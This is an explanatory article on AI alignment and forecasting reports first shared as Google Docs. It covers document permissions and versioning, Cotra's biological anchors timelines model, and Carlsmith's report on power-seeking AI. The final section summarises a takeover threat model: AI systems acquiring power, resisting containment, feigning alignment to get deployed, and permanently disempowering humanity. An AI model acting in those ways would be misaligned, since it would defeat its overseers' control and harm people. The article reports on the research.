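# Major AI alignment and forecasting reports first released as shared Google Docs

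## What a link-shared report is, and which reports came out this way

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. AI forecasting is the work of estimating when AI will reach given levels of ability and what will happen then. Much of the literature in both fields appears on forums, blogs and the websites of research organisations rather than in journals. Between 2020 and 2023, several long and influential reports came out even more informally, as shared files in Google Docs, Google's online word processor. Their authors let anyone with the link open the file, and posted the link on a forum with a short introduction.

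Three of the five main reports came from staff of Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. It employed researchers to investigate questions relevant to its grants. Another report came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. Most of the announcements were posted on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, and on the AI Alignment Forum, a sister site for alignment researchers. Posts on the Forum also appear on LessWrong.

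A link-shared document is a Google Doc, or a Google Drive folder of them, that anyone with the link can open. The release post is the forum or blog post that announces the document and links to it. Some of these reports later got a formal version, meaning a fixed text with a stable address, such as a paper in an online repository, a book chapter or a page on the publisher's own site.

A link-shared report differs from a private draft in who can read it. A private draft goes only to people the author has picked, and the author can ask each of them not to quote it. Anyone who has the link can read a link-shared report. According to Google, only people with access can open a Google Docs file set to "Restricted", while readers don't even need a Google account to open one set to "Anyone with the link". Some accounts also have a "Public" setting, which lets people find the file through a search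 engine. An author can therefore send a restricted draft to twenty reviewers, incorporate their corrections, and then make the report public at the same address by changing the setting.

Once the link is on a public forum, almost anyone can read the report. Authors did not always want that attention. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to spread the report widely, for example by posting key graphics on Facebook or Twitter, because the numbers were still in flux and there might be errors. Cotra could only ask, because the sharing setting doesn't limit who reads or repeats the contents.

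### Permissions, margin comments and version history

Google gives everyone who opens a file one of four roles. A viewer can read it and, unless the owner turns this off, download, print and copy it. A commenter can also add comments. An editor can change the text and, by default, share the file and change other people's permissions. The owner can do all of this and restrict what the others do. When authors share a file with anyone who has the link, they also choose which role those people get. For a report, they can realistically choose only viewer or commenter, since a public link with editing rights would let anyone rewrite it.

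Every file in a shared folder inherits the folder's access settings, so an author can release a report together with its spreadsheets and appendices in one step. Readers can see the owner's name and email address, but those who have not signed in show up only as "anonymous animals", so an author may have little idea who has been reading.

Google built Docs for groups of collaborators, and a large readership strains it. People can edit a file from at most 100 open tabs or devices at once; beyond that, only the owner and some of the editors can make changes. Posting a very long report to a forum and inviting comments in the margin is roughly the opposite of what Google advises. For a widely shared document that keeps crashing or lagging, Google recommends collecting feedback through a separate form instead of comments, and notes that shorter documents load faster.

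Margin comments are nonetheless the biggest difference between a Google Doc and a PDF. Google's *Use comments, action items, & emoji reactions* explains that a reader comments by highlighting a passage and typing a remark, which stays attached to that passage. Anyone with comment or edit rights can reply, so a long dispute over one number can take place beside that number. By default, the owner gets a notification of every comment, while other people are notified only of comments that mention them, according to the tutorial site GCFGlobal's *Google Docs*. That suits an author who is gathering corrections, but a reader who wants to follow the argument would do better with the comments under the release post, where the whole exchange is public and dated.

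When a discussion is over, a participant can "resolve" the comment, which removes it from the margin but keeps it in the comment history, where a user can re-open it. An empty margin is therefore weak evidence that nobody objected, since the author may have answered many objections and resolved them all. Google Docs also limits the number of comments a file can hold. When a file reaches the limit, Google tells users to make a copy without the resolved comments and continue there. The resolved comments stay in the original, so the discussion of a heavily commented report could end up split between two files.

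Google Docs keeps a log of a document's earlier versions, called the version history. Editors can use it to see who changed what, restore an earlier version or make a separate copy of one. According to Google's *Find what's changed in a file*, people without permission to edit cannot see the version history, so anyone who opens a report through a link as a viewer or commenter sees only the current text.

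Suppose a report puts the chance of some event at 10 percent in March, and a paper quotes that figure with a link to the document. In June the author changes the figure to 20 percent. A reader who follows the link in July finds 20 percent and cannot tell from the document whether the paper misquoted the report or the author revised it. An author can prevent this by listing changes in the document or sharing a copy of the older text, but Google Docs doesn't require either.

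Even for editors, the version history is an imperfect record. Google warns that it may merge revisions, and an older version of its help text said this was to save storage space. Authors can preserve a particular version by naming it, with a limit of 40 named versions per document. Owners can now permanently delete all the unnamed versions. The older help text doesn't mention this option, so it may well have been added after the reports were released, but it applies to any file that an owner still controls.

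### What arXiv, a DOI and a journal supply

The obvious alternative for most of these authors was arXiv, a free online repository where researchers, especially in physics, mathematics and computer science, post papers before journal review or instead of it. arXiv does not send papers out for peer review, so posting a report there doesn't show that it is right, but readers can be certain which text they are reading. Under arXiv's *Submission Version Availability* rules, every public version becomes a permanent part of the record, and authors may not remove it. Each version has a date stamp and a number. The plain identifier leads to the newest version, and adding "v1" or "v2" to the end leads to that specific version. In the example above, the paper would cite version 1, which would still give 10 percent.

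Authors can withdraw a paper from arXiv, but the withdrawal is a new version that gives a reason and contains no text, and the earlier versions stay available. Corrections also require a new version. arXiv's instructions in *To replace an article* apply this rule even to the comments field, because an edit without a new date stamp would in effect be backdated, which is open to abuse. The only exceptions are details such as a journal reference or a report number.

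Papers on arXiv can still change. Authors can alter the title, the author list and, in some cases, the entire content between versions, and arXiv accepts "living reviews" that grow every year. An arXiv paper can be as provisional as a Google Doc, except that each change leaves a public record.

A DOI, or digital object identifier, is meant to keep working when a file moves to a new address. *Understanding DOIs for preprints* (2025), from the biology paper repository bioRxiv, defines it as a unique string of characters registered with an agency such as Crossref or DataCite, which then keeps a record of the object and information about it.

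The text behind a DOI can change if the host's rules allow it. The DOI for the DOI Foundation's *DOI Handbook* always identifies the latest version, and the DOIs that arXiv assigns likewise lead to the newest version of a paper. Crossref asks publishers to give a preprint (a manuscript shared before journal publication) one DOI and the accepted article another, and to record a link between the two. If a serious error is found later, it asks the publisher to leave the original unchanged and explain the correction in a separate notice.

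Crossref also rules that a draft should not have a DOI, because it is unpublished. It defines a preprint as an early draft or manuscript that a researcher shares in a preprint repository or another dedicated channel. Link-shared reports fit neither category well. A Google Doc on a forum reaches far more people than most preprints, but no repository holds it and no agency has a record of it.

A journal adds peer review, copyediting and typesetting, which together produce what publishers call the version of record. It also gets the article indexed in the databases that researchers search. The publisher F1000 lets authors publish successive versions of an article. According to F1000's *Article versioning*, readers can cite each version separately, old versions carry a notice that a newer one exists, and articles that pass peer review are indexed in PubMed, Scopus and Google Scholar. A Google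 Doc comes with no such indexing. People find it through a link in a forum post, a newsletter or another paper, and if the link fails they may have nothing else to search by.

### The reports

Five reports are the main cases. Their subjects include transformative AI, which means AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task a human can.

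| Report and subject | Author | Release | Place of announcement | First formal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Draft report on AI timelines*, known as "biological anchors": when transformative AI might arrive | Cotra | 18 September 2020 | LessWrong and AI Alignment Forum | None |
| *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*: the case that misaligned AI could disempower humanity | Joe Carlsmith | April 2021 | LessWrong and AI Alignment Forum | arXiv paper, June 2022 |
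| *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*: how to train an AI to report what it knows | Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, for ARC | December 2021 | ARC's website, with discussion on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum | None |
| *AGI and Lock-in*: whether AGI could make values or institutions last for millions of years | Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman | 29 October 2022 | Effective Altruism Forum | Page on the website of Forethought, a research organisation |
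| *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*: how fast AI might go from useful to fully general | Tom Davidson | 23 January 2023 | LessWrong, AI Alignment Forum and Effective Altruism Forum | Page on Open Philanthropy's website, for one part of four |

The Effective Altruism Forum is a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of its readers also read LessWrong.

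The release dates are those of the release posts, because a Google Doc has no publication date and outsiders cannot open its history. Sources give three different dates for the lock-in report. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) announced it in a forum post, *AGI and Lock-In*, on 29 October 2022. Forethought's page for the report, *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), gives the release date as 12 October 2023, but Forethought's list of Shulman's articles, *Carl Shulman*, gives 8 October 2022. The forum date is the safest because it comes from the post's time stamp. The post now links to Forethought's page.

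Cotra, Carlsmith and Davidson each called their report a draft, while ARC presented its report as a finished publication. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses the word "draft" in its first sentence, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, still called it a "draft paper" when it hosted a talk on the work that March (GovAI, *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*). In its release post, ARC announced that it had "published" its first technical report and linked to a Google document, so readers had no later version to wait for.

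Davidson's report was released partly as a formal web page and partly as a shared document. The page on Open Philanthropy's website is Part 0, which contains the short and long summaries. Parts 1 to 3 and a folder of further materials are hosted elsewhere. Part 1, headed *Takeoff speeds report*, is a Google Doc that opens with an instruction to read the summaries first.

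## The biological anchors draft on AI timelines (2020)

The earliest of the five reports grew out of a question about grants. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, told the alignment podcast host Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether there was a plausible case, with a probability in the tens of percent, that transformative AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years. If there was, it made sense to spend more on AI risk and to make fairly specific bets about which institutions and kinds of system would matter. If transformative AI was at least 30 years off, slower projects such as working with high school students looked more attractive.

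Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to predict when transformative AI (TAI) would arrive by estimating how much computation it would require. In the 1990s Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others had taken a similar approach. They estimated how powerful a computer would have to be to match the human brain, and expected human-level AI once such a computer was cheap. Their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra told Filan that these forecasts underestimated the computation needed. A computer that could run a brain-like program isn't much use until somebody finds the program, and in modern machine learning people find it by training a model, which takes far more computation than running the finished one.

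### From the brain to a training bill

Cotra separately estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods and when somebody could afford that much. The draft measures computation in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A transformative model is one AI system that would speed up economic growth about tenfold if people ran many copies of it, so that the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

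Most of the training estimates come from one formula:

Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

- F is the number of FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model reading text, that is about three or four words.
- P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets.
- K·P^α is the number of data points the model needs in training. Bigger models need more data, and K and α fix how much more.
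- H is the effective horizon length, which is how many subjective seconds each data point takes up.

Multiplying H by the number of data points gives the total subjective time the model spends in training, and multiplying that by F gives the training compute in FLOP.

For F, Cotra began with the brain. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that each synapse (a connection between neurons) does the equivalent of 1 to 10 FLOP when it fires, and fires about once a second. That comes to roughly 10^15 FLOP per second for the whole brain. Many people find this too simple, since neurons may also do complicated computation internally. Cotra told Filan that the brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the computation inside each neuron would have to be enormous to change the total.

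A model built with 2020 methods would probably be less efficient than a brain. Human designs are often roughly 100 times worse than their natural counterparts. For example, eyes are smaller and sharper than cameras and take fewer resources to make. But a transformative model wouldn't have to do everything a brain does. Cotra weighed these points by judgement and chose a central value of 10^16, ten times the estimate for the brain.

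Cotra derived the parameter count, P, from F. Typical neural networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input, and Cotra guessed that a transformative model would have to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second. That range fits how often synapses fire, how fast people talk and how fast they react. The two ranges imply between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters, with a central value of 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

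The evidence on α was mixed. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, described it in a summary under Cotra's release post. Theory suggests that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which would make α equal to 1. One study of language models suggested 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, while another study of many kinds of task found 1.39. Cotra trusted the language-model study more because it measured the data needed to reach a target accuracy, and she chose a median of 0.8. At that value, a model ten times larger needs about six times as much data.

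### The horizon problem

Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty in these estimates. The idea behind H is that training makes small changes to a model and keeps the ones that help. If the task is to predict the next word, the trainer finds out almost at once whether a change helped. But if the task is to write a novel or prove a hard theorem, and a person grades only the finished work, one piece of feedback may take months or years of subjective time.

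There is a decent case for short horizons. Cotra thought models with short horizons could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5 percent of the economically valuable work people do, including customer service, personal assistance and repetitive factory work. Customer service calls, for example, last a few minutes, and the right reply usually depends on what the customer has just said.

The case for long horizons starts from how slowly standard training methods learn. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 3,000 years of human reading, and was still much less useful than a person in almost any job that involves language. Cotra argued that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. Evolution probably selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so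 it might take a similar length of time to tell which of two models learns better.

Cotra also listed ways around this. People can immediately reward behaviour that they expect to help later, as parents do with homework. A model might learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. OpenAI's system for the video game DOTA became a strong player with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game typically lasts about 20. Cotra treated horizons from one subjective second to several subjective years as plausible.

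Under this formula, training compute grows in proportion to horizon length. Cotra used K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 in a worked example. With those values and 3 × 10^14 parameters, the model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 data points. Multiplying by an F of 10^16 gives 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP for each second of horizon, which comes to about 2 × 10^34 FLOP for a one-hour horizon and about 2 × 10^38 for a one-year horizon. For comparison, training Google's 2022 large language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

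This is only a rough check, because Cotra worked with probability distributions rather than single numbers. Shah also multiplied central values and got 10^29 FLOP per second of horizon, then noticed that Cotra's own distributions were centred about ten times higher. A tenfold gap is small compared with the effect of the horizon, which alone can change the answer by a factor of a billion.

The worked example also contains a slip. Cotra was estimating the cost of a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can, assuming a horizon of one hour, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 billion parameters. The stated answer, 2 × 10^25 FLOP or about $200 million, is right for those inputs. But the printed calculation has 10^11 in place of the 3 billion, which gives about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly twenty times too much. The slip was still in a copy of the document from October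 2025.

### Six anchors and a median of 2052

The neural network estimates above are three of the six "anchors", one each for short, medium and long horizons. For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain-based value of F but assumed the model would need only about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. For the other two, she counted FLOP directly instead of using the formula, one over a human lifetime and the other over all of evolution since the first neurons.

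Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gave the median for each anchor in its 2022 illustrated guide to the report. The weights below are Cotra's, and each is roughly the probability that its anchor is the right basis for estimating how much computation a transformative model would take.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
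| Short-horizon neural network | H from 1 second to about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | H from about 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon neural network | H from 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with a horizon of years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | What all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
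| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

Cotra's replies under the release post and Shah's summary both give weights of 20 percent for the short horizon and 15 percent for the long horizon. Epoch AI's guide has the two reversed.

The lifetime anchor needed the most adjustment. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years performs about 10^24 FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its system for the game StarCraft. Cotra raised the figure about a thousandfold, then cut off the low end of every anchor's distribution and rescaled the rest. She argued that if slightly more computation than AlphaStar's were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have done so already, or at least made a great deal of money from a less capable one.

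To turn FLOP estimates into dates, Cotra projected how much computation developers could afford. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest country.

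Rough arithmetic shows how these trends lead to the 2050s. On an optimistic estimate, a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. By 2052 it would buy about 7,000 times as much. A budget of $500 billion, about 1 percent of the American economy after three decades of 3 percent growth, would then pay for roughly 3.5 × 10^32 FLOP. If algorithms had also become 7,000 times more efficient, that would be equivalent to about 2.5 × 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is more than the medians for the lifetime, short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors, and less than those for the long-horizon and evolution anchors. Every anchor has a wide spread around its median, so the overall chance that this would be enough is near a half.

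The full model gave a 10 percent chance that somebody could afford the final training run for transformative AI by 2031, rising to 50 percent by 2052 and about 78 percent by 2100. Transformative AI might come later because of regulation, reliability problems or a shortage of suitable data. It might also come sooner, for example through several specialised systems instead of one general model. Cotra guessed that these considerations roughly cancelled out and rounded the median to 2050, with 2040 as the most aggressive plausible median and 2080 as the most conservative.

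The spread matters as much as the median. Cotra told Filan that the estimate of training computation covered about 22 orders of magnitude, and that people should still be very uncertain after reading the report. Cotra hoped to change a habit of splitting into two camps, one expecting human-level AI any day now and the other expecting it in 70 years or so, and the report made views between the two easier to defend.

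### What Cotra put in the folder

On 18 September 2020 Cotra posted a link to a Google Drive folder. She had split the main text into four Google Docs so that it would load faster. Part 1 contained the overview, the definitions and the estimate of F. Part 2 covered training data, Part 3 covered the anchors, and Part 4 covered affordability and replies to objections. The blogger Scott Alexander gave the length as 169 pages in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), and Epoch AI put it at over 200 with the appendices. Open Philanthropy called the report informal, a description Alexander joked about because the report was so long and likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

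Cotra also included the working model in the folder. It consisted of a Python notebook that calculated the training estimates, a template spreadsheet for working out when the training would become affordable, and three completed spreadsheets with best-guess, conservative and aggressive inputs. The folder also contained appendices, figures and the data behind the trends in prices and computation. Ought, an organisation that built forecasting tools, had connected the notebook to its platform Elicit so that readers could see the values other people had chosen.

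Shah adopted the spreadsheet's output as a personal forecast, with changes that included dropping the genome anchor, shifting weight towards short and medium horizons, and assuming lower spending and more obstacles. The resulting median was about 2055. David Roodman and another reader each rebuilt parts of the model in Guesstimate, a web tool for calculations with uncertain numbers. A reader who disagreed with the 30 percent weight on medium horizons could open the spreadsheet in the same folder, change the number and see how the forecast date moved, though a conventional paper could have linked to the same files.

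In the cover note, Cotra called the report a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Open Philanthropy was making it public to gather feedback, inform thinking in the effective altruism community and let people elsewhere build on it, and might edit the text substantially. "Accordingly we have not done an official publication or blog post", Cotra wrote. As in the release post, Cotra asked readers not to share the report widely in a "low-bandwidth way".

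### Could a public post ask for discretion?

A reader soon asked under Cotra's post whether this request contradicted putting the report on LessWrong, where anyone could find and share it. Another user, Ben Pace, replied that Cotra probably had in mind one-line summaries in places like Twitter, where posts spread because they are catchy and lose their nuance. He said detailed discussion on the forum or in longer posts would be welcome. Cotra confirmed this.

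Another user, Raemon, instead assumed that part of the point was that the forum post "still buries things in a hard-to-navigate google doc", which made the report harder to cite and less likely to go viral. This would let Cotra get comments from a wider group while trusting that group to be careful. Raemon was guessing, and Cotra's confirmation was a reply to Pace. But the guess fits the cover note, since someone who expects to rewrite a report has good reason not to want other people's work to rely on its current numbers.

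Readers partly complied. In a draft summary for the newsletter, Shah left out the graphs of the final forecast, explaining in a note that they were in flux and easy to share. But the summary still gave the median of 2052, in bold, and the weight of every anchor. In the same thread, an Ought staff member explaining how to use the notebook posted a screenshot that showed Cotra's forecast next to those of two other people.

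The request kept some pictures out of a newsletter, but the headline number still spread beyond the forum. By 2022, Alexander was sharing the 2031 and 2052 figures with readers of Astral Codex Ten, a widely read blog. The median was the obvious thing to mention when writing about the report.

### Discussion by page number

The release post received 56 comments on LessWrong, many of them careful responses to particular passages. Readers had to say which passage they meant. A user called Vaniver commented while reading, starting with "pages 8 and 9 of part 1" and later reaching page 15. Another reader asked about a graph on page 13 of Part 1, and others pasted in paragraphs from Parts 3 and 4. Cotra answered many of the comments in the thread.

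Page numbers are an unreliable way to cite a Google Doc that its author may still edit. If Cotra had added a page near the start of Part 1, "page 15" would have referred to different text. The pasted passages have been more reliable because they preserve a little of the 2020 text even if the document changes or disappears.

Some of the exchanges were about the core of the model. Vaniver asked why doubling the horizon should exactly double the training data, when the relationship might follow some other curve. Cotra agreed that this was a big uncertainty, and said it had implicitly led to more weight on the short-horizon anchor and on the possibility that every anchor was too low. But Cotra still expected the simple rule to hold in clean cases. For example, inserting a blank frame after every frame of an Atari game should double the computation needed for training.

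Another reader thought it unfair to lower the probability of low-compute scenarios because nobody had built transformative AI yet, without also lowering the probability of high-compute scenarios because deep learning was advancing so fast. Cotra replied that she had already done this in her weights. Because the long-horizon and evolution anchors fit the evidence less well, she had given them 15 and 10 percent, compared with 20 and 30 percent for the short- and medium-horizon anchors.

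The genome anchor attracted the most detailed objection. One commenter argued that a genome is more like the handful of settings engineers choose before training than like a model's parameters. On that analogy, a human life corresponds to one complete training run, and developers might need only 10 to 100 runs to find good settings. Another reader estimated that this would bring the 50 percent date forward by 17 years, to around 2035, if everything else stayed the same.

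In the thread, the reader who asked about page 13 also asked why the distribution no longer had the two distinct humps they remembered from a February 2020 presentation. Cotra explained that the earlier lifetime anchor had assumed about one human lifetime of computation, while the current one assumed about a thousand. An outsider without edit access to the documents could hardly have learned of this change any other way.

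Cotra apologised for answering that question late. She had not checked the thread regularly and had received no email notifications, which comments in the margin would have triggered by default. Three months after the release, a user named Aaron copied the post with permission to the Effective Altruism Forum, where it received no comments. Aaron had warned readers there that Cotra might not see their comments.

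### Changes without a change log

Early in the thread, a reader who was preparing a list of disagreements offered to hold it back until the report was out. Cotra said there was no need to wait for a more official release, which "could take a long time since I'm prioritizing other projects".

Eleni, an intern working on AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, later announced a new version of the quantitative model in the thread. It added an anchor for the view that a scaled-up language model with the same effective horizon as GPT-3 could be transformative by itself. The new version's files were in the same folder as the old ones and had names beginning with "(GPT-N)". Cotra's best-guess spreadsheet did not take the new anchor into account.

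Eleni added that "a couple of minor numerical inconsistencies" between the report and the model had also been fixed, but didn't list them. Readers who had already copied a number from the report or the spreadsheets couldn't tell from the announcement whether it had changed. The old model files stayed in the folder, but readers had to find the differences themselves.

Smaller corrections left even less of a record. When a reader reported that a link went to the wrong place, Cotra replied in the thread that the link was gone.

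### Critics, a new forecast and a retrospective

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, published the best-known attack on the draft in 2021, an essay called *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. A commenter on the release post had praised the effort but raised a milder form of the same objection. Yudkowsky offered few numbers but expected AI sooner than Cotra did; Astral Codex Ten pointed to his half-serious bet at even odds on 2030. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy published a reply that December.

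Cotra had a partial answer to the charge that this was an old trick. Earlier forecasts had estimated only the computation needed to run a brain-sized program, while Cotra's also estimated the computation needed to find one. But that doesn't address the deeper objection, because all six anchors are still scaled to something biological. If that scale is wrong, dividing the weight among six anchors widens the range of answers without necessarily including the right one. Cotra's 10 percent for "none of these" covers only the possibility that the anchors are too low, whereas Yudkowsky thought the resulting dates were too late.

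Open Philanthropy also collected outside reviews in a public folder. According to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* (2022), Roodman wrote one of them in April 2020, five months before the draft came out. It became public in September 2022. Roodman mainly criticized the draft's "ecumenical" approach.

In August 2022, Cotra published a LessWrong post, *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, that moved the median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040. Cotra attributed the change mostly to further thought and conversation, and less to events. The cover note in the October 2025 copy of Part 3 did not link to the update, so a reader arriving from an old citation would not have learned on the opening page that Cotra's forecast had moved about ten years earlier.

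Alexander returned to the report in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, also released as an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, and called it the landmark AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s. Alexander credited Cotra with getting the importance of scale right and predicting the AI boom, but thought the forecast dates were much too late, mainly because of one input, the speed of algorithmic progress.

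Cotra had relied on the only study then available of how quickly algorithms improve, which found that the computation needed for a standard image-recognition task had halved every 16 months. Cotra thought progress on a transformative model would be slower, because researchers had been trying directly to reduce the computation needed for the image task, so the forecast assumed a halving every two to three years. Over a decade, halving every two and a half years reduces the computation needed for training by a factor of 16, while halving every 16 months reduces it by a factor of about 180. Alexander believed that even the faster rate would have given too late a date.

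This verdict is fairly generous, since it keeps the framework and attributes the error to a number that Cotra had little evidence to improve. Not everyone accepted it, and a LessWrong post titled *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* appeared on 15 February. A reader, David Schneider-Joseph, also raised a point that Alexander hadn't heard before. It started from Cotra's estimate that something was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than its biological counterpart, the kind of comparison that went into F. Alexander published this correction separately from the retrospective, as a numbered item in *Open Thread 422*, a general discussion thread on Astral Codex Ten.

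No formal version of the report ever appeared. Epoch AI described it as "still just a draft" in 2022. The cover note in the October 2025 copy of Part 3 still included the sentence about there being no official publication. The notes for the March 2026 Astral Codex Ten Podcast episode linked to the original Google Drive folder as the report.

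## Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI (2021)

In April 2021, seven months after Cotra's draft on when powerful AI might arrive, Open Philanthropy released another long report as a Google Doc. In it, Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate of the brain's computing power Cotra had used, asked how likely people were to permanently lose control of such AI.

*Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) begins with the idea that intelligent agents are very good at reshaping the world to suit their objectives, so building agents much more intelligent than humans is risky. Some people support this idea by noting that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive, because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control much of the process that produces AI.

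Carlsmith is particularly worried that AI systems might seek power. Whatever an agent is trying to achieve, it will usually do better with more money, computers and influence, so a good planner has a reason to acquire them and to stop anyone taking them away. An AI system with the wrong objectives might therefore work against the people trying to contain it, which even a disaster as damaging as a nuclear meltdown doesn't do.

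### The six premises

The argument concerns what Carlsmith called APS systems, which have three properties. They have advanced capabilities, meaning they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They plan, using a model of the world to pursue objectives. They are also strategically aware, meaning this model includes a reasonably accurate picture of what they could do with power over people.

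Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The last column multiplies the probabilities together as the argument goes along.

| Premise | Claim about the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
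| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures | Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
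| Catastrophe | This loss is an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

The whole calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 0.05. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by a system somebody built purely out of scientific curiosity.

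Carlsmith took the 65 percent on timelines from expert opinion, his own judgement and other work at Open Philanthropy. He didn't argue for it in the report, and he invited readers to substitute their own number. He thought strong incentives were likely because planning and strategic awareness would help with many of the tasks people want done. But collections of narrow, specialised systems might do those tasks just as well, and this possibility accounts for most of the other 20 percent.

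Carlsmith expected a fully aligned system to be hard to build, because machine learning developers search for a system that scores well on some measure of behaviour, without directly choosing or understanding its objectives. He was much less sure how hard it would be to build a system that behaves safely in practice, compared with a dangerous one that people would still want to use. A dangerous system could look good enough to use by pretending to be aligned, though Carlsmith thought this a fairly specific behaviour that people would be watching for. He expected ordinary testing to catch many other problems. But a company might knowingly risk using a dangerous system because it was profitable or because competitors were taking the same risk.

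The trillion-dollar threshold is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected smaller accidents first, which he called warning shots, and thought governments and companies would have strong reasons to act on them. But he was pessimistic about international coordination and expected the less responsible developers to continue. He thought people would more likely than not regain control even after a trillion dollars of damage. He said he hadn't thought very much about his 95 percent estimate for the final premise.

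Carlsmith asked readers to treat all these numbers as very tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the resulting probability ranged from about 0.1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood.

### Does a six-step argument make the risk look too small?

Some critics think that breaking a prediction into many steps makes the final number too low, a mistake that Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100 percent, so every extra step lowers the result. They also struggle to imagine a world in which all the earlier steps have come true, where the next step may be much more likely than it seems today.

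Carlsmith tried to guard against this with an appendix that restates the argument in three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. Their product is again about 5 percent, but this is a weak check because he had deliberately made his answers consistent with one another and admitted he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

The same objection came up in the comments on the release post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Rob Bensinger argued that a 5 percent risk means 95 percent confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident. Carlsmith replied that not splitting an argument into steps is also risky, because it can obscure how many separate things have to happen. He also doubted that scenarios outside his premises made up more than about half of the risk.

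On LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote about AI timelines, tested Carlsmith's estimate another way. He supposed at least a 10 percent chance of APS systems by 2035, and a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if they came that early, because people would have had little time to prepare. Together these give at least a 5 percent risk by 2035. Carlsmith's estimate for the whole period to 2070 was also 5 percent, which would leave no risk for the last 35 years. Carlsmith disputed the 50 percent. He wasn't convinced that early APS systems would improve very quickly, and he expected warning shots even if the systems came early.

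### From a Google Doc to a book chapter

Carlsmith introduced the report as a draft in his release post, which linked to the public Google Doc and invited feedback. He wrote that the work was part of Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project but reflected his own "rough, unstable" views, not the institution's. Many people had already seen the work at earlier stages, and he thanks 22 people for their input in the acknowledgements, including at least one author of each of the four other main reports that came out as Google Docs.

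The document's heading still reads "Draft: April 2021", but the text has changed. In the forum discussion, Carlsmith referred readers to footnote 178 for the range of 0.1 to 40 percent. He later wrote that it was "footnote 179, previously 178", and it is now footnote 181, so he has added at least three earlier footnotes, which the document doesn't list. Carlsmith had told Bensinger that he might revise the text to emphasize the higher estimates more. Footnote 181 now ends with the remark that one might find variation towards higher risk especially worrying. Readers can't tell whether that remark was there in April 2021 or whether the exchange prompted it.

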